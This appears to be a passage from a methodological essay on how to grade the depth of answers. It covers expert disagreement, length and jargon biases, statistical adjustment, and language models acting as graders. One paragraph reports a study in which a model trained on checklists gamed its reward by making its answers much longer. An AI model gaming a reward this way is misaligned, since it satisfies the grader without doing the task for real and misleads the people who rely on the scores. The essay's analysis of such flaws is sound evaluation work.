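Experts are less easily fooled by appearance, but they don't necessarily agree with each other, even on questions that should be easier to settle than depth, such as whether a proof is valid. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid.

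How much experts disagree depends on the material. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. According to Davies and colleagues' summary, over 98% accepted each of two textbook proofs, and over 98% rejected an argument based only on examples. But 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted a purely visual one. Experts probably also disagree more about the depth of unusual answers, so a project can expect less agreement on the most original ones.

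Experts also change their minds. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and technical validity, then scored some of the proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. A one-point shift is small, and the figures may come from as few as eight cases, since the published percentages are all multiples of an eighth. Even so, two experts can't be expected to agree closely if each often disagrees with their own earlier scores.

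*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is the most relevant study for long AI-written reports. It compares five human experts, four of them with PhDs, with the model grader in ScholarQA-CS2, the institute's benchmark of computer science questions. The model grader scores reports for coverage, relevance and citation quality. The experts read three reports on a question and ranked them by overall quality, with ties allowed, so each ranking gives three pairs of reports to compare.

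On 200 randomly assigned questions, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. With three possible verdicts, they would agree by chance at least a third of the time if one expert used each verdict as often as the other did. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be at most 0.33, about the same as for journal reviewers.

Hwang and colleagues counted a pair of reports as a disagreement if one expert called it a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs count as half an agreement. That can't be right as described, since counting every disagreement as half an agreement would raise the total to only 77.5%. The figure would make sense if these pairs counted as full agreements. In that case, the experts chose opposite winners only 17.1% of the time, and most of their disagreement was about whether two reports differed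 enough to matter.

Agreement also depended on how similar the reports were. When the team kept only two systems of clearly different quality, the experts agreed on 73.1% of the pairs. Low agreement on a benchmark may therefore mean that the systems are close in quality rather than that the experts are poor judges.

### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the model grader's scores matched the choices of people with deeper expertise. In their near-expert condition, four of the experts each graded reports on five existing questions that they had marked as within or near their field. In the deep-expert condition, all five experts wrote five new questions each, on topics they knew intimately, and graded the reports on those questions. The model grader's scores matched 65.0% of the experts' preferences in the near-expert condition and 57.3% in the deep-expert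 condition.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet match a deep expert. This is plausible, because a deep expert may know of a missing result or a misused method that the model doesn't, but the numbers hardly support it. The percentages come from 60 and 75 pairs. If the true rates were equal and every pair were independent, a gap this large would still appear more than a third of the time. Three pairs from one ranking are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

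The two conditions also differed in other ways. The questions were different, and one expert took part in only one condition. The team had lost access to Elicit, one of the report-writing systems, and replaced it with another for the deep-expert questions. The replacement probably doesn't explain the drop, since Elicit's reports had been a major source of disagreement between the model and the experts. The deep experts had also written their own questions, which is a more serious confound. People who ask a question often have a particular answer in mind, and a model grader could miss that even if it knew the field as well as they did.

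The other results don't form a simple pattern either. On randomly assigned questions, where the experts' knowledge fitted the topic least, the model matched their preferences on only 51.6% of pairs, less than in either of the other conditions. The model agreed with the experts about which passages were irrelevant more in the deep-expert condition than in the near-expert one (54.7% against 43.3%), but it agreed less about whether citations fully supported the claims (53.3% against 63.3%). The study doesn't show whether deep experts agree with each other less than near-experts do, because the 55.0% figure comes from the randomly assigned questions.

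A follow-up gives firmer evidence of a difference. Hwang and colleagues showed the experts 151 passages on which they and the model had disagreed about relevance, along with the model's reasons where it had given any. The experts insisted on their own answer in 15% to 17% of cases in both conditions. In the remaining cases, they more often switched to the model's answer in the near-expert condition and more often called the disagreement subjective in the deep-expert condition.

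Near-experts may have switched because the model taught them something or because they couldn't find the flaw in its reasons. Either way, a project that uses near-experts to check a model grader should collect their scores before showing them the model's, because otherwise some of the agreement will come from deference.

### Matching graders to the purpose

Hwang and colleagues recommend using deep experts to grade qualities that require deep expertise, and near-experts to check whether a model grader can stand in for a general user. To grade depth, a person needs to know enough to notice if the central step of an answer is false or missing, and knowledge beyond that may add little.

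A chemistry graduate can grade the two answers about salt. A researcher who studies the surface of ice would also spot the empty answer, but might mark the plain one down for leaving out details that the question didn't ask for. Grading a report on value iteration requires someone who can follow a convergence proof. Grading a proposed solution to an open research problem requires a deep expert, and possibly several, because only a few people may have thought about the central step. Sometimes nobody available can follow the answer, and the graders need a different kind of help.

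Novices are the right graders for measuring how deep an answer seems to the public, for example in a study of whether people overtrust fluent answers. But it is a problem if a developer trains a model on those ratings and describes the result as depth.

A project that can't afford experts for everything can have near-experts grade the whole batch and experts grade a random sample of it. Jones and Sirl did a small-scale version of this. The lecturer and a PhD student each made 50 comparisons of the calculus scripts, and a statistical check did not flag either of them as out of line with the students. The check is weak because their 100 comparisons were among more than 3,000, so they would have had to disagree quite badly with the students to stand out. A more informative check is to calculate how often near-experts and experts score the same answer higher, especially on pairs where the plainer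 answer is the deeper one.

### Testing graders before hiring them

Degrees and self-reported familiarity are poor guides to whether someone can grade a particular set of answers. A short test is better. An expert prepares 20 pairs of answers on the subject, and candidates choose the deeper one in each. The pairs should separate depth from appearance:

- In some pairs, the deep answer is short and plain and the shallow one is long and technical.
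- In as many others, the deep answer is the long and technical one, so that candidates can't pass by always choosing the plain one.
- In the rest, the answers look alike, but one rests on a false mechanism, such as the claim that salt melts ice by giving off heat.

With a pass mark of 15, someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing, someone who is right 80% of the time will pass in about four cases out of five, and someone who is right 90% of the time will almost always pass. Candidates should also explain some of their choices in a sentence, since a person can pick the right answer for a bad reason. A second expert should take the test before any candidates do. If that expert disagrees with the key on several pairs, the key is probably wrong or the pairs are too close to be useful.

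The test has to cover the subject the person will grade. Someone who passes a chemistry test may still be a novice in economics. In Eriksson's experiment, having a postgraduate degree did not generally keep people from being swayed by a meaningless equation.

Competent people can also grade carelessly. Jones and Alcock discarded all the comparisons by one mathematics postgraduate who had made most of them in under ten seconds, too fast to read two pages of calculus. No single minimum time suits every task, though, since the mathematicians who compared 40-word answers about proof took a median of 10.6 seconds. Hiding a few test pairs among the real ones is a more direct way to catch graders who have stopped reading.

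## Separating depth from length and jargon

Deeper answers often have to be longer, and they often use more exact terms. Adding that sugar would also work makes the plain answer about salt both deeper and longer, and a chemist who explains the melting by entropy has to use the word "entropy". A grader who gives long, technical answers high scores may therefore be recognising depth or just reacting to length and jargon. These can be confounds, meaning features that vary with depth and also affect the score by themselves.

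### Why correlation can't settle it

Longer essays tend to get higher scores. In most of the studies reviewed in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), essay length and score have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7. In one study, a formula based only on word count accounted for 53% of the variation in human scores. Graders may be biased toward length, or students who understand more may have more to say.

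Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using 2,389 English essays, each written in 30 minutes by school students in Germany and Switzerland. They combined the students' English grades, reading and listening test scores, and opinions of their own writing into one measure of proficiency. Proficiency and background factors such as general cognitive ability explained 38% of the variation in the essay scores. Adding essay length raised this to 62%.

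This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The essays were about whether teachers need good relationships with students more than they need knowledge of their subject, and a student who had thought about that question would probably write an essay that was both longer and better. The analysis controlled for proficiency as measured by tests and grades, but it did not measure how much thought a student had given the question.

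In the two HelpSteer datasets, length seems to matter much less. The table gives each feature's correlation with helpfulness.

| Feature of the answer | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity rating | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity rating | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Number of characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues take the lower figures in HelpSteer2 to mean that complexity and verbosity had less influence on its annotators. But the answers had also grown longer, from an average of 497 characters to 1,493. If people like extra detail only up to a point, the correlation will fall once most answers are near that point, even if raters care about length as much as before. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found a similar pattern in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, where raters preferred longer answers until they became repetitive.

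Complexity also adds almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness once correctness is known. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525). A regression by Wang and colleagues that also included coherence, complexity and verbosity accounted for 73.0%. The correlation of 0.24 between complexity and helpfulness therefore mostly reflects that the more complex answers were also more correct.

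For grading depth, the correlation between complexity and verbosity would be more useful than either one's correlation with helpfulness. It can't be worked out from the published figures, since any value from −0.88 to nearly 1 would fit the HelpSteer column. Both datasets are public, so anyone who plans to use the complexity scores can and should calculate it first.

One of the training experiments gives weak evidence that verbosity and complexity overlap. When Wang and colleagues left out the verbosity ratings, the reading grade of the model's answers fell from 8.66 to 8.33, about half as far as when they left out the complexity ratings. But leaving out the coherence ratings lowered it slightly more, to 8.27, so the drop may have little to do with verbosity in particular.

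Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret. The HelpSteer guidelines count a reply as verbose if it is either long-winded or detailed, so padding and useful detail can get the same rating.

### Adding words without adding content

An experimenter can separate length from content by changing only the length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, did this at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. They chose ten paper reviews and padded each one by hand. They repeated the summary in other boxes of the review form, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out answers the reviewer had already given as multiple choice. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

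The evaluators were 458 of the conference's reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers). They worked in relevant areas but had not handled the papers being reviewed. Each saw one version of one review and did not know that the experiment was about length. On a 7-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29.

The evaluators also rated four criteria on 5-point scales. Padding raised the rating for coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37, support for the reviewer's judgements by 0.31, and understanding of the paper by 0.25. Coverage probably rose most because a review with plenty of text in every box looks complete. Understanding, the closest of the four to depth, rose least, which is some reason to ask graders a narrow question about understanding instead of a broad one about quality. But the reviewers could have added this padding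 without understanding the paper any better, so the rating for understanding should not have risen at all.

There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to depth scores. The padded reviews were almost three times as long as the originals, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a 20% difference in length. A copied abstract may also be useful to an evaluator who doesn't know the paper, and Goldberg and colleagues note that people more familiar with a paper might react differently.

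Expertise doesn't seem to stop graders from rewarding length. Padding raised the meta-reviewers' scores by 0.39 points and the ordinary reviewers' by 0.58, but there were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference could be due to chance. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced essay raters' scores correlated slightly more strongly with length than novices' scores did.

Checklists have a similar weakness, because a longer answer has more chances to include each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 as it was trained to satisfy checklists. Longer answers met more of the items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether an answer met the items that required something to be absent. The study doesn't establish that the checklists caused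 the growth, but it is a good reason to include some items that require something to be absent. A checklist for the salt question could require that the answer not present "cryoscopic depression" as the cause of the melting.

### Long words and technical terms

Many writers think long words impress readers. Oppenheimer (2006) reports in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* that 86.4% of 110 Stanford students surveyed admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent.

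Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that using needlessly long words backfires. In one, 71 students each read an excerpt from a graduate school application and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read a version with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by its longest available synonym. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain admission), the original excerpts averaged 0.67 and the inflated ones −2.1.

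Automatic replacement could have made the essays worse by introducing words that didn't quite fit, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse, replacing the long words in part of a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. Clumsy replacement can't explain this result, because the version with replaced words scored higher.

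The statistical evidence for the effect is weaker than Oppenheimer's description of it as "extremely robust". The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the first experiment, but the published test result corresponds to about 0.09. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect.) The p-value for the dissertation abstract is almost exactly 0.05. Still, the results are all in the same direction.

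These readers could also follow the text, so they could see that the long words were needless. People who can't follow a text can't judge this, which may be why a meaningless equation and irrelevant neuroscience impressed people outside the relevant fields. Oppenheimer also warns that experts may react differently to jargon, because they read it easily and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

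For modern AI-written answers, the best evidence comes from counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built 100 pairs for each of five features, including length and jargon. To make a jargon pair, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite an answer with more technical terms, then rewrite the result in simple language. Rewriting by a model changes more than the vocabulary, so they left out the original and compared the two versions that the model had rewritten.

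Three online workers then chose the version they preferred, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

| Feature added | Human majority preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The reward models had a mild preference for length. They were close to neutral about jargon, which people clearly disliked.

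The human votes on length are less reliable than the table suggests. The published agreement rate implies that only 14 of the 89 majorities on length (16%) were unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, although these workers could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity less likely.

People in this study preferred the shorter answer, while Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators preferred the padded review. One likely reason is that the conference evaluators saw only one version, while the online workers saw both side by side, which makes it easy to notice that the longer one adds little. The texts and the people also differed, so this is a guess, but it is a point in favour of paired comparison.

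The workers chose which answer to an everyday question they preferred, which is not a judgement of depth. Some pairs probably also differed in content. For the length pairs, GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But in the printed example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. A grader who preferred the long version could have been rewarding the extra facts.

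The pairs for vagueness are closer to a test of depth. One version touches briefly on many aspects of the question, and the other covers one aspect in more detail at roughly the same length. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs, but the human judges were the researchers, who knew the experiment's purpose.

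Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 ordinary pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the counterfactual pairs. The researchers suggest that jargon stands out more when it is the only difference. Another explanation is that in ordinary pairs, the answer with jargon is often better informed, and people choose it for its content. A reward model trained on those choices can easily learn to reward the jargon itself.

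### When technical or confident wording is a good sign

Hosking and colleagues tested whether complex language is associated with accuracy. They instructed older models, such as Llama 2, to answer in different styles. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 60 answers per style.

| Style the model was told to use | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
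| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, as if to a child | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Complex, with technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues conclude that complex answers are less likely to contain factual errors. If so, a grader who trusted them more would sometimes be right. But the gap between 25.0% and 18.6% is about four answers, which could easily be due to chance.

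Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones. The crowd workers' ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed and at 0.53 with how complex it seemed. A project that controls for length and jargon but not for tone could therefore miss the larger problem.

Specialists are also sensitive to wording. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) had 142 people, mostly psychologists from PhD students to faculty, rate the methods of invented non-experimental studies. They rated the methods 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher when the abstract used statistical language such as "predicts" instead of causal language such as "causes". More than half failed a question about which abstracts used causal language.

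This isn't clearly a bias, though. "Predicts" is a weaker claim than "causes", and a study without an experiment supports the weaker claim better, so a careful reader could have given it the higher rating. Both versions in a counterfactual pair therefore have to make the same claims about the same topic, and checking this takes someone who knows the subject.

### Instructions and retraining

The simplest remedy is to tell graders to ignore length and style, but people find such instructions hard to follow. Fleckenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainee teachers told to grade essays on content alone still marked them down for spelling, grammar and punctuation. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge each kind of error separately. When an answer belonged to a different question, the workers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also wrongly marked it as less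 factual.

Graders can also overcorrect. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or faintly, by a printer low on toner. Those with the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer argues that they knew the printer had made the essay hard to read and made too much allowance for it. A grader who has heard a lot about empty jargon might similarly mark down an answer that needs its technical terms.

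Developers can change a reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had much of a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add that feature to the answer people had rejected. They then retrained the reward models on these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the share of pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' RewardBench scores hardly changed.

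Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so retraining may not have helped with length. Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect reward model, because the human votes were noisy.

The method adds jargon only to losing answers, so a reward model can learn to penalise jargon. This suits developers who want answers that the public prefers, but a reward model for depth should ignore jargon. It would do better with pairs in which the deeper answer gets added jargon as often as the shallower one.

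### Matching and rewriting

Another option is to compare only answers of similar length. In a separate analysis of whether authors favour reviews that recommend accepting their papers, Goldberg and colleagues used only pairs in which the longer review was at most one and a half times as long as the shorter. This is practical with thousands of reviews, but some difference in length remains, and the method discards every pair in which one text is much longer because it explains much more.

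Closer matching is difficult because few essays have the needed combinations of quality and length. Fleckenstein and colleagues wanted a set of essays in which quality and length were unrelated, but only 22 of the 350 high-scoring essays in their pool were short, and only 15 of the 195 low-scoring essays were long. They selected 45 essays, five for each combination of three quality levels and three lengths, and had 84 trainee teachers grade nine each.

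The trainee teachers gave the short essays higher grades than the long ones, 3.11 against 2.70 on a scale from 0 to 5. The gap was widest among the low-quality essays, at 2.33 against 1.49. This seems to show a bias against length, but it could also come from the researchers' use of trained raters' scores to define quality. If those raters gave some credit for length, a long essay that scored only 2 must have been worse in other ways than a short essay that scored 2, and even unbiased teachers would have given it a lower grade.

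Fleckenstein and colleagues consider this possibility but think it implausible that beginners would be less biased than trained raters. Their data are consistent with both explanations. A project that matches answers on expert depth scores faces the same uncertainty, because any preference the experts have for longer answers is already part of their scores.

Projects can also have a language model rewrite all the answers in a common style before anyone grades them. The technical answer about salt would then shrink to one plain sentence, and graders would see much more easily that it is empty.

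But if the instructions also call for 60 words, the model may well fill the space by adding the missing mechanism. The grader would then be scoring the model's addition instead of the author's understanding of salt. Rewriting can also remove depth. If "colligative" becomes "a property of solutions", the answer loses the point that the effect depends on the number of dissolved particles. The project therefore needs someone who knows the subject to check a sample of the rewrites for added or missing claims.

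If the project controls how the answers are written, it can avoid some of this by setting a word limit, as Davies and colleagues did with their 40-word explanations of proof. The limit has to leave room for a deep answer, and 40 words would be too few for the plain answer about salt, which has about 50.

### Statistical control

Researchers who can't change the answers often adjust for length afterwards. One way is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things go together among answers of the same length. Suppose that a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with experts' depth ratings and 0.6 with length, and that the depth ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with length. Then

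partial correlation = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.20 ÷ 0.69 = 0.29

The numerator subtracts 0.6 × 0.5, the correlation between scores and depth that would arise from their shared connection with length. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variation that remains in both when length is held constant. Among answers of equal length, the grader's scores therefore correlate only weakly with depth.

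Applying the same formula to length gives the correlation between scores and length among answers of equal depth. It is (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.75, or 0.47, so this grader responds more to length than to depth.

Only part of the fall from 0.5 to 0.29 is due to length bias. If a grader never rewarded length itself, long answers would score higher only because they tend to be deeper. The correlation between scores and length would then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the partial correlation between scores and depth, controlling for length, would be 0.45. This is still slightly below 0.5 because answers of equal length differ less in depth than answers in general.

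The loss is greater if the project uses the adjustment to correct the scores themselves. Removing the part of the first grader's scores that length predicts halves their correlation with depth, to 0.25. Length predicts a quarter of the variation in depth (0.5 squared), and the correction removes this along with the bias. The plain salt answer would lose points for the added sentence about sugar, even though that sentence makes it deeper.

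In this example, length alone predicts the experts' depth ratings as well as the grader does. Adding length to the grader's scores, with equal weight, gives the best prediction, with a correlation of 0.56 with the experts' ratings. So if a project only wants to rank the answers it already has, removing the effect of length can make the ranking worse.

The argument for removing the effect of length from depth scores is that length is linked to depth only while authors have no reason to pad their answers. Training a model on uncorrected scores rewards padding. The correction also helps when comparing AI systems that write at different lengths by default.

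In 2024, Yann Dubois, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a length correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. They fitted a regression that predicts the language model's choices partly from the difference in length, then calculated how often each system would win if that difference were zero. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, which uses votes by the public, from 0.94 to 0.98. This shows better agreement with popular preference, which may itself depend on length, but it does not directly measure depth.

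Controlling for word count also leaves the effects of jargon, formatting and tone in the scores. A project can add measures of these to the regression, but those most correlated with expertise, such as the number of technical terms, are also the most likely to remove real depth from the scores.

The safest course is to publish both the original and the adjusted results. If two systems swap ranks after the adjustment, experts can read a sample of the longer answers and mark what the extra words add. The adjusted ranking is better if those words are mostly repetition, and the original is better if they are mostly reasons and consequences, like the sentence about sugar.

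## Using a language model as the grader

A language model can apply a checklist to a long report for a few cents, while a person may need hours. One early test of whether models can recognise depth used grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us", from a 2015 study. In that study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had asked 198 people to rate how profound the sentences were on a scale of 1 ("not at all profound"), 2 ("somewhat"), 3 ("fairly"), 4 ("definitely") and 5 ("very profound"). Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave the same sentences to GPT-4 and five smaller models. People had given the 30 meaningless sentences an average of 2.56, while GPT-4 gave them 3.70.

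GPT-4 overrated meaningless, mundane and motivational sentences by amounts that didn't differ detectably. Its high scores for the meaningless ones therefore look less like gullibility than a habit of scoring everything high, and subtracting a constant would have removed much of the problem. Four of the smaller models had a worse fault, because they overrated the meaningless sentences in particular.

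People didn't do well either. A meaningless sentence deserves a 1, and the human average was about halfway between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound.

Adding one or three scored examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4's ratings of the meaningless sentences to about the human level, which is still about a point and a half too high. Its ratings of the other sentences didn't change, so the examples didn't just make it stricter overall.

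Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step made no difference. However, Herrera-Berg and colleagues had the models answer with a single token (a word or part of one), so the models apparently couldn't write out any reasoning before giving a score. The result is therefore weak evidence about current models, which can reason at length before they answer.

The models in the experiment are now several generations old, so the results don't describe today's graders. The test is still easy to run on a current model, but it needs new sentences, because the model may have been trained on the originals and their ratings. Herrera-Berg and colleagues made 60 new sentences in 2023, and the models rated them much as they had rated the originals.

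### Setting up the grader

The prompt should contain the question, the answer and the same written definition of depth that a human grader would get. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how much the wording can matter. They sorted political texts into categories using written rules, and had 13 language models do the same. When they rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, agreement among the three researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

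They had written the new rules themselves, so part of their gain may come from having thought about the hard cases. But most of the recent models also agreed with them more, and the models had only the text of the rules. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer rules. Nakamura and colleagues also found that explicit rules mattered more than techniques such as assigning the model a role. For example, telling a model what an answer about salt has to explain should help more than telling it that it is a professor of chemistry.

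Like a human grader, the model needs an anchor and a scored example for each level of the scale. Any later test of the grader should leave out these examples and cover other subjects, because a model that has seen scored answers about salt may learn only how to grade answers about salt. It also helps to have the model state the answer's central reason before giving a score. For the technical salt answer, the model should write "none, it only renames the effect". This statement may not reveal what produced the score, but a person can quickly check it against the answer.

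In paired comparisons, the grader should see every pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, where two models compared research proposals on five criteria. Depending on the criterion, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict in both orders for 83% to 92% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 72% to 88%. Both models changed their verdicts most often when they judged significance. If the verdict changes with the order, the project can count the pair as a tie.

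Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance, but they don't remove bias. Herrera-Berg and colleagues ran each of their tests 20 times, and GPT-4 still averaged 3.70. After a few runs, rewording the prompt slightly is more informative than repeating it exactly. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small prompt changes altered the label more often on texts that people also disagreed about.

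The last step is to compare the model's scores with those of several people. Many projects do this, but the result is easy to misread.

### Why agreeing with experts is not enough

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of model-written answers to questions in their fields. A model grader agreed with the dietitians about which answer was better in 68% of comparisons, and with the psychologists in 64%. Choosing at random would give about 50% agreement. Whether 68% is good depends on how often two dietitians would agree with each other.

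By a common standard, therefore, a model grader is good enough if it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alien Space of Science* that GPT-5.5 met this standard. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had five of them judge each of ten pairs of research reports written by an AI system. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

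Those numbers don't require a grader with any special insight. Suppose that in every pair, each expert independently has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular report. Then

two experts agree: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

a grader that always picks the more popular report agrees with an expert: 0.70

The grader does better because only the expert's side of the comparison contains random error. When two experts disagree, either may have made a random error. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of 15 experts would agree with a new expert 68% of the time.

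The estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, and at 54% the model would predict the popular choice less accurately than a single expert. The model matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

If the figures hold up, GPT-5.5 predicts what a typical expert will prefer better than another expert does. That is useful for predicting which reports such experts will like, but it doesn't show that those reports are better. If only one expert in five notices a fatal error, a grader that misses it will agree with the other four and score high on agreement.

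The standard is just as weak for scores. Suppose two experts' scores have a correlation of r, and the model's scores have a correlation of c with the part that the experts share. If the model's errors are unrelated to any one expert's, then

correlation between the model and one expert = c × √r

This is higher than r whenever c is higher than √r. If r is 0.30, a common figure for graders without shared training, c needs to exceed only 0.55. A model with c just above 0.55 can agree with each expert as well as the experts agree with one another, while failing to account for nearly 70% of the variation in what the experts agree on.

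Experts may agree for reasons other than depth. In the earlier example, the graders' scores had a correlation of 0.30 with each other, and half of that came from a shared liking for technical vocabulary. A program that measured only that vocabulary would have a correlation of 0.39 with each grader (the square root of 0.15). Because this is higher than the correlation between two graders, the program would appear to be better than a human grader.

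By this reasoning, models should beat the standard most easily when people agree least, and the results of Nakamura and colleagues fit that. On the seven tasks where the three of them agreed poorly, their alpha was 0.28, and agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 for every model except the oldest. On the seven tasks where they agreed better, their alpha was 0.61, and the same models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

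Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, found the same pattern in business advice. Six AI systems answered 413 questions that professionals had written from their own cases, and two experts ranked the six answers to each question. DeepSeek v4-Pro also ranked them. It was chosen because it was not one of the six systems, and models tend to favour their own writing. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the model and one expert.

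Exaggerating the differences between scores can't by itself raise Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the answers. Arnal and colleagues nevertheless call the model's advantage an artifact of exaggeration. On a five-point scale, the model gave the best system an average of 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

A better explanation may be that the model ranked the same systems highest on question after question. The experts' average ranks for the six systems ranged from 2.13 to 4.87. Based on these averages, a grader that always ranked the systems in that order, without reading any answers, would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.52 with an expert's ranking. That is about 0.4 on Kendall's scale, which usually gives lower values. So this grader would also have agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other.

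The model may still have read the answers well, since 0.47 is higher than 0.4. But most of its agreement with the experts could come from recognising which system wrote an answer, for example by its style. A project can rule this out by comparing answers from a single system or from systems of similar quality.

The comparison with people is also fairer if we leave out one expert at a time and check whether that expert or the model comes closer to the average of the other experts. This requires at least three experts per answer, and preferably five. It also requires more than ten pairs. Narrowing the interval in the study by Artiles and colleagues from 26 percentage points to 10 would take about 70 pairs.

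### When models agree with each other

Agreement among several model graders may not be a sign of quality, though some projects treat it as one. In the study of European Court cases, Raina and colleagues had the three law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) rate how thoroughly each analysis covered the steps of the Court's reasoning. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09, but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

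Raina and colleagues conclude that the models' grades followed a pattern of their own instead of human judgment. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the students' average was unreliable. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.23 for the average of three. Even a perfect grader would then correlate at only about 0.48 with that average, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 was about two thirds of that limit, and Opus's 0.16 was about one third.

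The steps that the students and the model graders criticized most are better evidence. The students saw the most serious weaknesses in the last step, deciding whether restricting someone's freedom of expression was necessary. For two of the three prompts used to produce the analyses, the model graders gave their lowest ratings to the previous step, deciding whether the restriction had a legitimate aim.

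A close reading of one case, about printed material sent to a Turkish prisoner, supports the students. The Court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, which helped to justify the restriction. GPT-5.4's analyses missed this point. An analysis can go through every step in the right order and still miss the reason that decided the case, and a grader who looks mainly at structure would not notice.

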